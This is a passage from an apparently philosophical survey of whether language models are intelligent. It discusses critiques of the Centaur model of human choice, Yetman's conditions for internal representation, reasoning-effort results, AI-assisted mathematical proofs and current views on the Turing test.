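Vafa and colleagues trained other networks on the board game Othello, and one that learnt from computer-generated games recovered the rules, so the taxi experiment doesn't show that transformers can't learn a world's rules. The taxi networks were also specialised systems that learnt from directions alone, so we can infer little from their mistakes about the maps that a large language model of 2026 may contain.

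### Predicting people's choices

Centaur, a language model from 2025, reproduces human behaviour instead of solving problems. Binz and colleagues made it by further training LLaMa-3.1 on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments covered memory, learning and gambling, among other things, and the researchers had rewritten each one as text.

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task, but Centaur could predict people's choices in many kinds. On tasks outside its training, it did better than models designed for them. Training also made its internal activity more similar to human brain activity. Binz and colleagues therefore proposed Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

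Critics accept that Centaur's predictions are good but dispute what they show. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse Centaur's makers of an "ascription fallacy", inferring from a machine's human-level performance that it works as humans do. They don't find it surprising that Centaur's predictions match people's choices, because its training rewarded such matches.

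Their main test uses the two-step task. Suppose a player chooses between two doors. The left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue room, and either room may contain a coin. The player takes the left door, ends up in the blue room, and finds a coin. A player who repeats whatever paid off will take the left door again, while one who considers where the doors lead will take the right door, because it is more likely to lead back to the blue room. The task distinguishes these two ways of choosing, much as the cross-shaped maze distinguished rats that repeated a turn from rats that went to a place.

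Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the task without training them on people's choices in it, and some matched the human data about as well as Centaur did. Models without such training could also match human brain activity closely. Matching human choices or brain activity therefore can't be evidence that Centaur's training gave it a specifically human way of thinking. But the comparison doesn't show how any of the models reached their predictions, so it can't rule out that they all share some process with people.

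Other tests are more damaging. Richardson and colleagues describe a test in which researchers removed the instructions for a task or made them misleading. Centaur often still predicted the choices of people who had read the correct instructions, though people who had read different instructions would have chosen differently. In another test, small changes in wording altered what a task meant to people, and Centaur's choices no longer matched theirs.

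One possible explanation is that Centaur relies on a person's earlier choices, which are part of the text it receives. Someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times out of ten will probably pick it again, and an observer can predict this without knowing what the options are. Centaur could therefore predict people's choices well without sharing their reasons for making them.

These tests were also behavioural, and they show that Centaur's outputs differ from people's when the inputs change. The two are therefore not even weakly equivalent outside the conditions in which their outputs match. But when researchers compared how people and machines worked through tasks, as well as what they chose, Centaur behaved more like people than agents built from the most capable models did, though it could still be distinguished from people.

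### Finding states that do some of the work

None of these tests settles whether language models work out their answers or look them up. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that their behaviour depends at least partly on internal representations, and not entirely on memorised material and a table consulted with some randomness. On his account, it is enough for an internal state to represent something if it meets four conditions:

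- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system is able to use that information.
- Using it enables the system to behave robustly towards the thing, so that small changes in the circumstances don't matter.
- The state is among the causes of that behaviour.

His example is a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock. If a visitor uses it to find her way, it represents the streets to her and not the ink, because only the information about the streets guides her actions. If she only uses it to mop up milk, she isn't using it as a map.

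Yetman doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. A visitor who holds the map upside down will reliably go wrong, but she still has a map. Similarly, a model that fails the same question six times out of six might have the right information but use it badly.

By these conditions, the discovery that a taxi network's internal states encoded the car's location showed only that the information was there, as information about rainfall is in tree rings. To find out whether the network used it, an experimenter would have to change the state to match a different corner and see whether the network then proposed turns that were legal there. Yetman thinks experiments of this kind are how we can learn whether a system uses its information. They resemble the lidocaine injections that showed which part of a rat's brain was guiding its turns.

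Researchers can use the same method to look for intermediate steps. Suppose a network is adding 2, 3 and 4, and we suspect that it first adds 2 and 3. We run it again on 6, 1 and 4, and copy the state that we think holds the first subtotal, now 7, into the original run. If the answer changes from 9 to 11, the state was acting as a subtotal. The same effect with many other numbers would be strong evidence that the network calculates in stages. A table with a separate entry for every combination of three numbers has no such state, just as McDermott's finished table had no single belief about Herb. In a technique called causal abstraction, researchers use such tests to try to match a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler procedure.

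Varying how much a model works before it answers provides less direct evidence. Many models write out intermediate steps first, and users can adjust how much effort they put into this. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and rule-following groups in which it would get all 16 answers right rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent. For questions about images, the share rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Across all the groups, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0 per cent without written working and 44.7 per cent at high effort. Some other models gained nothing from extra effort.

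A machine that had stored every answer would not benefit from writing out steps, so these gains suggest that the models calculate at least some of their answers. But the written steps don't always record the calculation reliably. Kelly and colleagues found 42 responses, mostly from small models, in which a model derived the right result step by step and then gave a different answer.

Yetman claims only that representations drive some of what language models do, so the models could also rely on a good deal of memorised material. People are similar, in that most of us remember seven times eight but work out seventeen times twenty-eight.

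### Proofs that nobody had stored

A system can't retrieve an answer that doesn't exist yet. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues mention a version of the result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. They also mention progress with AI on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

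These results are much better evidence against pure table look-up than passing a Turing test. The interrogators' small talk resembled millions of conversations in the models' training data, but no text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nor can anyone credit the proof to the programmers, as Block did with his machine's puns. Lean also checks the proof without a human judge, who was the weak point of Turing's game, so a system can't get a false proof accepted by sounding human.

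A computer could not find a long proof by trying every possibility. If a proof takes 1,000 steps and there are ten options at each, there are 10^1000 possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. A program that finds such a proof must have some way of deciding which steps are promising.

The proofs don't show how the AI systems found them. A system might do it by concentrating on promising steps, as Deep Blue did with chess moves, and few people would call Deep Blue intelligent. Mathematicians use a much wider range of knowledge than chess players do, which weakens the comparison, but showing that a system isn't a lookup table still doesn't show that it is intelligent. People also helped with some of this work, so the credit for a proof may belong to mathematicians and programs together.

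Any person who could prove such a theorem could also count coffee mugs, so we are used to inferring a wide range of abilities from one impressive one. That inference is unsafe with language models. Anyone applying a behavioural definition that requires breadth, such as Coelho Mollo's, would have to weigh the proofs against the failures in Kelly and colleagues' exam. If those failures are mostly in vision, they count for less than an inability to subtract would.

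### Where philosophers and scientists now stand

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts the current disagreement by what people say about the Turing test. Some think language models have passed it and are therefore intelligent, or at least show signs of intelligence. Others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and a third group denies that they have passed.

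Jones and Bergen's results make the last position hard to defend if the test is a typed conversation of five or fifteen minutes with an ordinary interrogator. It is easier to defend if passing requires fooling experts for hours. The inference from passing to intelligence also looks weak, because a persona and some slang affected the result more than anything we would normally call intelligence.

Segersven and Henttonen propose using the imitation game to test whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, rather than whether it is intelligent. They also think that Searle and Block, who held that passing might be mere mimicry, underestimated how much competence fluent conversation takes. This is fair for real machines, which can't store a large enough table of conversations. But it doesn't answer Block, whose imaginary machine used such a table to converse with full competence.

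Grzankowski and colleagues offer a more careful argument from behaviour. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen-pal. We would infer that the pen-pal had a mind without ever seeing him, so it would be arbitrary to reject that inference just because he turned out to be a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that conversation gives us a reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, unless we have grounds not to. They recommend much more caution about attributing consciousness.

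A failure to generalise might defeat it. If a pupil does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in another teacher's, the tutor will suspect that the pupil has memorised the questions. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts against an ability only if there is no better explanation for the failure. This seems the right way to treat the results above. A street map is useful for finding detours, so the taxi networks' failure to handle them is strong evidence that they had no coherent map. But a model that miscounts half-hidden keys may just see badly, so its mistake is weak evidence about how it reasons.

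Grzankowski and colleagues rely on behaviour, but they treat it as evidence that further discoveries could outweigh. They contrast language models with systems that give canned responses. Someone who discovered that a pen-pal's letters all came from a stored list would have a good reason to stop attributing intelligence to the pen-pal, but a behaviourist about intelligence could not accept this as a good reason.

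Da Pelo and colleagues want evidence about mechanisms before they attribute human-like cognition to an artificial system. They score the system on how closely its structure resembles that of the natural one, how general it is, and how well its performance matches. They accept that the resemblance can't be complete. They also object to "functionalism", by which they mainly mean being satisfied with matching inputs and outputs, though Lewis's functionalism requires more than that.

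Their standard suits the question of whether Centaur explains human psychology, but it is too strict for deciding whether a system is intelligent. As they point out, an aeroplane doesn't explain how birds fly, because it works in an entirely different way, but it does fly. Similarly, Block's Martians could be brilliant even though they would score badly for resemblance to human beings.

Yetman's less demanding conditions require only that internal states carry information and that the system use it. Martians could meet them, and Block's lookup-table machine seems not to. But a thermostat appears to meet them too, and hardly anyone thinks a thermostat is intelligent. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, and the device uses the bend to switch the heating on and off, even when someone opens a window, so the strip represents the temperature under these conditions.
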